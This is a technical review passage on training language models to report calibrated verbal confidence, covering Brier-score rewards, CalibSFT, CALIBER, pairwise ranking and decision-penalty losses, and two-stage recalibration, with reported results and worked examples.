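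Some newer models do not concentrate their confidence at high values, so an explanation based on that concentration applies to many models but not all. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that analyze satellite images, Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 2%, and all of those runs were correct.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the high default inside two three-billion-parameter models. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raises the stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. When they partly cancelled the effect of ten such components in Llama-3.2-3B, its ECE on a set of factual questions fell from 0.570 to 0.063. A slightly stronger intervention lowered ECE further, to 0.020, but raised the Brier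 score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy hadn't changed, because the answers were already fixed, so the stronger intervention probably made the confidence less informative even though it improved calibration.

### Why rare values get little training

Suppose a model's answer has probability p = 0.3 of being correct, and the model writes its confidence as "0.9" in 98% of cases and "0.3" in the other 2%. The expected Brier loss is 0.57 for "0.9" and 0.21 for "0.3", so the model should write "0.3" far more often.

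The first proposition of Wang, Luo and colleagues shows how slowly training makes this change. As with the tokenized Brier score, the gradient for a number's logit is the number's probability times its expected reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. The reward is the negative Brier loss, which averages −0.563 here. The gradient for "0.3" is 0.02 × 0.353, or about 0.007, which is small because the model rarely writes "0.3". The gradient for "0.9" is 0.98 × (−0.007), or about −0.007, which is small because the model writes "0.9" so often that its expected reward is close to the average. If the model wrote each number half the time, both gradients would be about 13 times as large.

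More generally, if one number has probability 1 − ε, the absolute gradients of all the numbers add up to at most 2ε. In the example, this limit is 0.04 and the actual sum is 0.014.

Sampling makes the problem worse. In 85% of groups of eight responses, all eight would have a stated confidence of 0.9, so there would be no other confidence to compare it with during training.

The proposition limits the speed of learning but doesn't change the best report. With small steps of equal size, raising the probability of "0.3" from 2% to 50% takes about nine times as long as raising it from 20% to 50%. A long enough run would reach 50% from either starting point, but the runs in the paper lasted only 160 steps.

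The second proposition concerns the loss that remains. If s is the chance that the model writes a number within δ of p, the expected Brier loss is at least

p(1−p) + δ²(1−s).

In the example, if δ = 0.6, only "0.3" counts as within δ, because "0.9" is exactly 0.6 away from p. So s = 0.02, and the bound is 0.21 + 0.36 × 0.98 = 0.563, which is the model's actual expected loss. The best of eight drawn numbers would still have an average excess loss of 0.36 × 0.85, or 0.31.

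This bound follows from the earlier formula p(1−p) + (q−p)², which penalizes distance from p, not using few distinct values. A model that wrote only "0.9" and "0.3" would incur no such penalty in the opening example if it always chose correctly between them.

The two propositions don't fully explain why calibration improves while discrimination doesn't. The model also uses the same parameters to write its confidence after every answer, so training can lower average confidence by making a common number such as "0.8" more likely after all of them. Lowering confidence only on wrong answers requires samples in which the model wrote a low number after a wrong answer, and those are rare.

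### Training curves and benchmark results

Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, a method that asks for confidence before the answer. During training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14. AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

The eight responses to each question contained up to 5.3 different confidence values on average, so these models' confidence was less concentrated than in the 98% example. But it varied mostly among high values, and training rarely sampled low ones.

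The paper's main results seem to contradict these curves. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.824 for the RLCR model. The results probably differ from the curves because they cover different questions. The curves probably describe the training questions. The appendix doesn't name the data behind them, but it counts confidence values over eight responses, the number used in training, while the benchmark tests used 4 or 32. For all three methods, the training program kept only questions that the model answered correctly in some of its eight attempts and incorrectly in others. The benchmarks also include questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

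If a model's confidence depends only on how hard a question is, its AUROC can be much higher on a full set of questions than on the ones it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Suppose a third of the questions are easy and always answered correctly, a third are hard and never answered correctly, and the model answers each of the rest correctly half the time. If it reports confidences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for the three groups, its AUROC is 0.94 on all the questions but 0.5, which is chance level, on the third group alone.

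Results on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.819 to 0.936 on AIME 2024, where each of 30 problems contributes 32 responses and telling the problems apart helps a great deal. But the choice of questions doesn't explain everything. On MinervaMath, also a complete benchmark, RLCR cut ECE from 0.477 to 0.231 but barely changed AUROC, from 0.608 to 0.616. The model's confidence also varied too little between benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

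The untrained model's AUROC was about 0.72 on both kinds of data, so leaving out the easiest and hardest questions doesn't by itself lower AUROC. RLCR probably taught the model to recognize hard questions while making it somewhat worse at separating its right and wrong answers to the same question. Testing this directly would require computing AUROC within questions.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B with four variants of a Brier reward. The agent played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and at every step stated the probability that its current attempt would succeed. Training reduced ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 5.7% of steps belonged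 to successful attempts.

AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara then measured AUROC separately between tasks and between attempts at the same task. Between tasks, it rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one variant's gain was clearly larger than chance. Within tasks, it was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after, with no detectable improvement. The agent got better at judging which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, training did raise AUROC within tasks, by 0.07 over the first three steps, so a Brier reward can sometimes teach an agent to distinguish between attempts at the same task.

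### CalibSFT

If rarely written values get little training, a developer can make the model write them more often before reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues do this with a stage of supervised fine-tuning called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question from the untrained model and check which are correct. They then replace the confidence in each response with a target,

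t = m·a + (1−m)·z,

where a is the share of the 50 responses that were correct, z is 1 if this response was correct and 0 if not, and m is a weight between 0 and 1 (λ in the paper). The default is m = 0.5.

If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the targets at m = 0.5 are 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, as in the DCPO example. In general, the two targets differ by 1 − m. At m = 1 they are both 0.4, so the model isn't trained to be less confident in its wrong answers to this question than in its right ones. It can still learn to be less confident on harder questions.

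The mixture doesn't change the best single confidence for a question. The average target in the example is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate. The expected squared error (q−t)² is lowest when q equals the average target, so a model that had to give the same confidence for every answer to the question should still report 0.4. The paper proves this for all strictly proper scores.

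If the model can tell some of its answers apart, the target introduces the same kind of bias as CREDO's. With 50 responses and m = 0.5, the best report is 0.51·p + 0.49·a, but the targets for a question also have about 73% less variance than the plain labels. RLCR then trains the confidence against the label itself, so the bias may not last.

The theorem also doesn't quite describe the fine-tuning. It concerns the loss on a reported number, whereas CalibSFT trains the model to predict the text of the target with the usual logarithmic token loss. A model that couldn't tell its answers apart would learn to write "0.70" 40% of the time and "0.20" 60% of the time. The average is right, but the variation adds 0.06 to the expected Brier loss. This variation is useful in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which needs different numbers to compare.

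Since 61% of the raw targets are 0 or 1, Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled the same number of responses for every target value. With this balancing, the fine-tuned model's three most common numbers made up 47% of its responses, compared with 92% without it. Balancing also lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.817 to 0.799. The researchers didn't compare the two versions after reinforcement learning, which is where balancing is supposed to help.

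The model also learns reasoning and answers from correct responses only, but it learns confidence from all responses. Training confidence on correct responses alone raised ECE from 0.142 to 0.170.

### Varying the mixture

Wang, Luo and colleagues compared values of m by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a smaller set of 5,400 responses, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets on other subjects.

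| m | Mathematics: AUROC | Brier score | Other subjects: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.681 | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.389 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.188 | 0.669 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.177 | 0.678 | 0.308 |
| 0.75 | 0.759 | 0.200 | 0.658 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.199 | 0.572 | 0.357 |

Both m = 0 and m = 1 did worse than the mixtures. At m = 0, every target is 0 or 1, so the model learns to write extreme numbers. At m = 1, the model still had an AUROC of 0.733 on mathematics, presumably because it recognized hard questions.

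When m is above 0.5, an incorrect answer can have a higher target than a correct one, which is the paper's reason for not going higher. At m = 0.75, for example, a correct answer to a question with a 10% success rate has a target of 0.325, while an incorrect answer to a question with a 90% success rate has a target of 0.675. At m = 0.5 or less, every correct answer has a higher target than every incorrect one. The results on mathematics are consistent with this choice, but m = 0.75 had the best Brier score on other subjects, so the best value isn't firmly established.

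### Results with RLCR

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

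Starting RLCR from the CalibSFT model improved calibration and discrimination. The gains on mathematics were far larger than the variation across three random seeds. On MinervaMath, where RLCR alone had barely changed it, the combination raised AUROC from 0.616 to 0.730. AUROC also rose for the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested.

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become less confident in general, but what it learned about recognizing wrong answers didn't transfer to other subjects. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above its original level, although it also used only mathematics for training.

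The use of more distinct confidence values probably explains only part of CalibSFT's improvement in AUROC. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the model used about 87 different values on a typical mathematics benchmark, up from 16 with RLCR alone. But when the model could say only "low", "medium" or "high", CalibSFT still raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.736 to 0.796. CalibSFT may help mainly by teaching the model to use the low end of the scale after wrong answers.

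Extra training may also explain some of the gain. Collecting the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning took 9, compared with 127 for RLCR alone. The paper doesn't include an RLCR run with the same total computation. Collecting ten responses per question would take only about 32 GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the responses for other reinforcement learning methods.

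### Confidence before and after reasoning

The mixed target combines the chance that a particular answer is correct with the chance that the model will solve the question in a new attempt. A user needs the first to decide whether to trust the answer, and a developer needs the second to decide how many attempts to pay for.

Yang and colleagues show that the correctness of one answer is a poor estimate of a question's success rate. They used several such estimates to predict whether at least one of 64 attempts at a question would succeed. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the correctness label of a single response gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while a probe trained on success rates gave 0.013. The label had the larger error even though it is perfectly accurate for the response it describes.

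In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states its confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after reasoning and answering. The first confidence can depend only on the question, so its target is the model's success rate over 32 attempts. The second can also depend on the reasoning and the answer, so its target is whether that answer is correct. Each confidence has its own squared-error reward, which is added to the reward for a correct answer.

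The confidence stated before reasoning also collapsed to a few values, and never recovered, when the researchers trained everything together from the start. Its target is the same for all attempts at a question, so if the model writes similar numbers each time, their rewards hardly differ. The rewards for correctness and for the later confidence vary much more and dominate the update. The researchers therefore trained the early confidence alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7B model and 100 of the 500 with a 30B model.

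They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on held-out mathematics problems. For CALIBER, the table scores the confidence stated after the answer.

| Method | Confidence stated | Target | 7B: ECE | AUROC | 30B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After | This answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After | Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
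| DCPO-lite | After | Half of each | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | Before | Success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | Both | Success rate, then this answer | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The 30B CoCA-lite model is well calibrated but has almost no discrimination. It got 82.8% of the problems right, so reporting 0.828 every time would give a Brier score of 0.142, and its actual score was 0.143. Because the model states its confidence before reasoning, no loss could train it to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. It could still have separated easy questions from hard ones, but it barely did.

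COREA-lite trains the confidence stated after the answer only on the success rate for the question, as CalibSFT does with m = 1. It still had a higher AUROC than RLCR with the 7B model. On a test set with questions of varied difficulty, a less noisy target can make up for not distinguishing between answers to the same question.

CALIBER improved both ECE and AUROC for the 7B model on mathematics. On three question sets outside mathematics, that model's average ECE was 0.157 with CALIBER and 0.285 with RLCR, but its average AUROC was 0.69 with both. For the 30B model on mathematics, CALIBER gave slightly better ECE but no better AUROC.

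Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether the match between position and target matters. Outside mathematics, CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version in all six comparisons and a higher AUROC in four. The ECE differences were largest on average for the 30B model, but the training schedules also seem to have differed there. The swapped version trained on both targets together for only the last 100 steps, while the 30B CALIBER model did so for 400.

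Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER carries over to new subjects because the early confidence makes the model estimate whether it can solve the question. The 7B model's early confidence is consistent with this, since it was much lower on SimpleQA than on mathematics. But the explanation doesn't fit the 30B model, whose early confidence was high on both. It averaged about 0.88 on SimpleQA, where the model got 5% of the questions right, and about 0.93 on mathematics, where it got 82% right. The 30B model's later confidence did distinguish its answers on mathematics, averaging 0.87 for correct answers and 0.65 for incorrect ones, so nearly all the useful information came from the reasoning and the answer.

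## Adding a ranking or decision term to the Brier loss

Training on the Brier score often corrects a model's overall confidence without teaching it which answers are doubtful. Some researchers therefore add a separately weighted term to the loss that directly rewards good ranking or good decisions. Some of these terms are lowest when the model's confidence matches its probability of being correct, but others push confidence past that point and can harm calibration.

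### A pairwise ranking loss

Gradient descent can't maximize AUROC directly, because a small change in confidence usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A pairwise ranking loss instead compares each correct answer with each incorrect one through a quantity that changes gradually. If the correct answer has confidence q₁ and the incorrect one q₀, a common choice is the hinge loss,

max(0, g − (q₁ − q₀)),

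which falls to zero once the correct answer leads by a margin g. The combined loss is

Brier loss + λ · ranking loss,

where each loss is an average and λ is the ranking weight.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.8 chance of being correct and the other half a 0.4 chance. If the model reports 0.6 for all of them, both terms raise confidence in the first group and lower it in the second. Once it reports 0.8 and 0.4, the expected gradient of the Brier loss is zero. But with a margin of 1, the ranking loss keeps falling as the gap widens, because in half of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one comes from the first group and the incorrect one from the second, while the reverse is true in only a twelfth. At λ = 0.24, the combined loss is lowest when the model reports 0.9 and 0.3.

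With a margin of 1, the best report in general is

q* = p + λ(p − ā) / (2ā(1−ā)),

cut off at 0 and 1, where ā is the overall accuracy. The ranking term therefore stretches confidence away from the overall accuracy in both directions.

The terms can also conflict before the gap is wide enough. If the model reports 0.95 and 0.90 for the two groups, the Brier loss lowers both, while the ranking loss raises the first and lowers the second. The ranking loss depends only on differences in confidence, so it can't correct general overconfidence.

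Too much weight on the ranking term can worsen the ranking, because stretching preserves the order of the answers only until some reported confidences reach 0 or 1. Suppose three equally common groups of answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. At λ = 2, the best reports are 1, 1 and 0, so the first two groups are tied and AUROC falls from 0.824 to 0.778.

Other ranking losses behave differently. The table again uses the two groups with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and λ = 0.24. AUROC is 0.708 in every row.

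| Ranking loss | Best reports | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, margin 1 | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hinge, margin 0.4 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 |
| Hinge, margin 0.2 | 0.78 and 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Logistic, on log-odds | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 |

A small margin pulls the groups together because, once the gap between them exceeds the margin, only pairs in the wrong order affect the gradient. A margin of 0.4 causes no distortion here because it happens to equal the true gap, but a single margin can't match every gap in a real data set.

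The logistic loss doesn't depend on such luck. It is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the log-odds of the correct answer's confidence minus the log-odds of the incorrect one's. Each pair's loss falls as d rises, but moving the two groups apart raises d for pairs in the right order and lowers it for pairs in the wrong order. These effects balance when the odds of the two groups differ by the right factor. In the example, pairs in the right order are six times as common as pairs in the wrong order, and the true odds, 4 and 2/3, also differ by a factor of six. With any number of groups, the logistic ranking loss is lowest when every log-odds is right up to a shared constant, and the Brier loss sets that constant to zero.

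Strictly, propriety is a property of a score for one report, while a ranking loss scores reports in pairs. The equivalent property for the combined loss is that honest reports minimize its expected value. The Brier loss plus the logistic ranking loss has this property at every λ, but the Brier loss plus a hinge ranking loss usually doesn't. Combining the goals therefore doesn't force a trade-off at the optimum, although a particular ranking loss can create one.

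### Comparing real and blank images

A model that answers questions about images can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. *Grounded or Guessing?* proposes a method called BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking) to make confidence reflect this. It trains a probe on the model's activations just before the model answers, once with the real image and once with a black one. The loss adds a Brier term and a ranking term to the label-weighted logarithmic loss described earlier. For questions the model answered correctly, the ranking term is

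max(0, g − (q_real − q_black)).

This compares two views of one question instead of a correct answer with an incorrect one. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

The ranking term should conflict little with the rest of the loss, because the probe can satisfy it by lowering its confidence for black images while keeping its confidence for real images at p. No other term constrains the confidence for black images, and users never see it. The full loss still isn't proper, because the label weight moves the loss-minimizing confidence away from p and the unweighted Brier term only partly corrects this.

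The researchers trained the probe on one question set and tested it on seven, six of them new. The table shows averages over five models.

| Loss | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.786 |
| Without ranking | 0.081 | 0.196 | 0.753 |
| Without Brier | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.780 |
| Weighted logarithmic loss only | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.752 |

Removing the ranking term worsened both discrimination and calibration, but the evidence is much stronger for discrimination. AUROC fell for all five models. ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.075 when the researchers pooled the models' answers before computing it, but the average change across models was within the range of chance, and ECE for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.089 to 0.049.

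The ranking term worked mostly by reducing confidence in wrong answers, from an average of 0.49 to 0.42. Average confidence in correct answers fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. Among answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, accuracy was 64% without the term and 72% with it.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit because the probes with terms removed were not retuned. A separately tuned probe with only the weighted logarithmic loss had an AUROC of 0.766 and an ECE of 0.093. Compared with that probe, the two extra terms together added 0.02 to AUROC instead of 0.034.

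*Grounded or Guessing?* argues that the right training signal can overcome the trade-off between calibration and discrimination, which its lead author had earlier called persistent. The results support this on average across models. But the ranking term also gives the probe new information from the black images, so the results don't show that a ranking loss would improve both calibration and discrimination if it used the same data as the Brier loss.

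### Medical images and an anchor at 0.5

A trade-off does appear in the results of *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to write their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each question came in four versions, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The target confidence for each version was a, the success rate over ten responses.

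Their loss has four terms:

- **Brier.** A tokenized Brier score, which penalizes (q − a)².
- **Anchor.** A penalty on (q − 0.5)², meant to stop confidence from collapsing to extreme values.
- **Alignment.** A penalty on the squared gap between the change in confidence and the change in success rate from one version of a question to another.
- **Answer preservation.** A penalty for changing the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Without it, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA, one of the test sets, fell from 46% to 31%.

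For MedGemma, the tuned weights were 0.2 on the Brier term, 0.8 on the anchor, 2 on alignment and 1 on answer preservation. The anchor makes the loss improper. With only the Brier and anchor terms, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 0.2a + 0.4, where a is the probability that the answer is correct, so even an answer that is certain to be correct should get a confidence of 0.6.

The alignment term restores most of the differences between versions of a question, but it doesn't change if all four confidences shift by the same amount. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the real image and 20% with the black one, whichever options it sees. If the loss weights every version and every comparison equally, the confidence that minimizes it with the real image is about 0.75. For another question, which the model gets right 90% of the time in all four versions, that confidence is 0.58.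 Minimizing the loss can therefore give lower confidence to the answer that is more likely to be right, and applying an increasing function to the confidences can't correct the order.

The table shows MedGemma's results on OmniMedVQA, the dataset the training questions came from. SteerConf, one of the comparison methods, prompts the model several times with different instructions about how cautious to be and combines the results.

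| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.628 |
| SteerConf | 69.6% | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.693 |
| ConfTuner | 69.3% | 0.074 | 0.194 | 0.708 |
| Full loss | 80.5% | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.926 |
| Without alignment | 71.9% | 0.166 | 0.191 | 0.736 |

Senoglu and colleagues explain the trade-off by noting that the other methods keep confidence close to overall accuracy, which gives a low ECE but separates right and wrong answers poorly. This explanation accounts for SteerConf's numbers, but it doesn't show that an AUROC of 0.926 requires an ECE of 0.184.

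Most of that calibration error looks removable. On OmniMedVQA, the fully trained model answered 80.5% of questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 0.64 (0.72 on correct answers and 0.32 on incorrect ones). This underconfidence of 0.16 accounts for most of the ECE, and it is what an anchor at 0.5 would cause on an easy set. ECE was only 0.097 on PMC-VQA, where accuracy was close to 50%, but 0.184 again on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, where accuracy was 23%. Relabelling the OmniMedVQA confidences could remove at least 0.034, the square of its ECE, from the Brier score of 0.111.

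The anchor is therefore a more likely cause of the high ECE than the alignment term. Removing alignment from MedGemma's loss lowered ECE only slightly and eliminated most of the gain in AUROC. It also lowered accuracy by nearly nine points, so the two models' scores are based on different answers. For Qwen2-VL, removing alignment raised ECE from 0.136 to 0.200 and lowered AUROC from 0.884 to 0.835. None of the experiments that removed a single term removed the anchor, which would have tested this explanation directly.

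### Rewards for order

In *EviRank*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) study recommendation, where a language model ranks 20 products and the method gives a confidence for each position. They add a pairwise ranking loss, with weight λ, to a squared-error calibration loss. As λ grew, recommendations kept improving, but the quality of the confidence peaked and then fell. They explain that a large λ pushes confidence towards extreme values, as the hinge example would suggest. They chose λ = 0.25.

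The calibration loss in EviRank is not a Brier score, however, because its target is a discount that depends only on where the right product appears in the list. The target is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, so a model could reach zero loss by always giving those numbers, regardless of how often its first choice was right. Yan and colleagues say they don't aim for calibrated probabilities, and their confidence measures test whether more confident recommendations are better. They found a conflict between a ranking loss and this target, which is little evidence about whether a ranking loss conflicts with honest probabilities.

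Other methods reward the order of a model's written confidence scores. *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) introduced CONQORD, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both good responses and higher confidence in better responses. A newer method, ORCE, which Hathidara cites, applies what its title calls "order-aware alignment" to verbalised confidence. A reward that depended only on order could be proper but not strictly proper, because different scores can have the same order. It would need a Brier term or later recalibration to produce probabilities.

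### Penalties for wrong decisions

A decision term penalizes wrong choices based on the reported confidence q. Suppose a program treats an answer as correct if q is above 0.5 and as incorrect otherwise, and the loss adds a fixed penalty h for each mistake. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty is h(1−p) above the threshold and hp below it. Reporting q = p minimizes the expected penalty, so the Brier loss plus this penalty is still strictly proper. The penalty works like a threshold weight with a spike at 0.5.

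For a threshold of 0.9, the two kinds of mistake need penalties in the nine-to-one ratio given earlier. Penalizing only accepted incorrect answers makes the loss improper. If p is 0.95, lowering the reported confidence to 0.9 adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss but avoids an expected penalty of 0.05h, so misreporting lowers the expected total loss whenever h is above 0.05.

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, studies the version for classifiers with several classes. With three or more classes, the Brier score can favour a wrong decision over a right one. In Brier's original form, which sums the squared gaps over all classes, a forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% scores 0.653 if the first class occurs, so its top choice is right. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% gets a better (lower) score of 0.520 if the second class occurs, even though its top choice is wrong. Adding a penalty for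 wrong top choices guarantees that every right decision scores better than every wrong one if the penalty is larger than (c−2)/(2c), where c is the number of classes. This threshold is 0.4 for ten classes, while an earlier proposal used a penalty of 0.9. For two outcomes the threshold is zero, so the Brier score of a model's confidence in its own answer needs no such penalty.

Ahmadian proves that the Brier score stays strictly proper with a penalty of any size, provided that a fixed rule picks one class when several tie for the highest probability. If every tied class counted as correct, a forecaster could avoid the penalty by giving all classes equal probability. With true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this forecast would have a lower expected loss than the true probabilities for any penalty above about 0.093.

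The penalty has no useful gradient, because a small change in the forecast rarely changes the top choice. Ahmadian therefore trained image classifiers with the ordinary logarithmic loss and used the penalized Brier score only to decide which saved version of each classifier to keep. The table averages results over four settings with ten classes, made hard by small training sets, wrong labels or both. Macro-F1 measures the quality of the decisions, with equal weight on every class.

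| Penalty | Macro-F1 | ECE | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Every increase in the penalty that improved macro-F1 also raised ECE. The gain in macro-F1 is uncertain. In the planned comparison of the 0.9 penalty with one just above 0.4, the average gain across eight settings was 0.0036 (95% interval −0.0020 to 0.0092). In a later test with 47 classes, the largest penalty raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.019 without improving macro-F1.

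A strictly proper score can lead to worse calibration here because propriety assumes a forecaster can report any probability, whereas the selection rule could choose only among saved versions of an imperfect model. With a large penalty, the score depends mostly on the number of mistakes and very little on the probabilities, so the rule selects a version that makes fewer mistakes even if its probabilities are worse. Recalibrating each version before selection, as Berta and colleagues propose, might remove much of this conflict, but the experiment didn't include that step.

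### Ranking first, calibrating afterwards

Instead of using a combined loss, one can train for ranking alone and then fit an increasing function that maps the finished model's scores to new values. The second stage can't damage the ranking, so the two goals don't have to be weighted against each other. In the hinge example, the function would map 0.9 and 0.3 back to 0.8 and 0.4.

Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026), in *MLPlatt*, compared the two approaches on product searches at Allegro, an online marketplace. The task was to rank the products in each search and predict the probability of a click on each. For the two-stage approach, they trained a ranking model and then fitted a small network, MLPlatt, that converts the model's scores into probabilities. The network also receives the search context, such as the user's device and the search phrase, but nothing else about the individual product.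 A penalty in its loss keeps the probability rising with the ranking score, so products within a search keep their order. Without the penalty, the network noticeably changed the order in 2.2% of searches.

The combined alternative was Regression-Compatible Ranking (RCR), an existing loss that takes a weighted average of a probability loss and a ranking loss. In the table, ECE is an average over device types, NDCG (higher is better) measures the order of products within each search, and AUROC compares clicked and unclicked products across all searches.

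| Method | ECE | NDCG | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCR, ranking weight 0.001 | 0.0376 | 0.5058 | 0.650 |
| RCR, ranking weight 0.01 | 0.0394 | 0.5061 | 0.648 |
| Ranking model, then Platt scaling | 0.0277 | 0.5082 | 0.567 |
| Ranking model, then MLPlatt | 0.0021 | 0.5082 | 0.635 |

The two-stage model had a far lower ECE than either combined model and ranked slightly better within searches, but its AUROC was lower. RCR's ECE didn't rise steadily with the ranking weight, as a weight of 0.1 gave 0.0380, so it isn't clear that the ranking term caused the poor calibration.

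Much of MLPlatt's advantage comes from using the context. Ordinary Platt scaling of the same ranking model, which uses only the score, only reduced ECE to 0.0277. With MLPlatt, AUROC also rose from 0.567 to 0.635 while NDCG stayed the same, because MLPlatt can use the context to raise every probability in one search and lower every probability in another. This changes the order of results across searches but not within a search. A similar second stage for a language model could use the subject of the question to correct overconfidence in one field and underconfidence in another, without reordering answers to the same question.

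Bajger and colleagues recalibrated only the ranking model, and the comparison would be fairer if they had recalibrated the RCR models too. Part of the difference in ECE may be calibration error that MLPlatt would also have removed from the RCR models. If recalibration closed that gap, RCR's higher AUROC would be a reason to train on both goals together and still calibrate afterwards.
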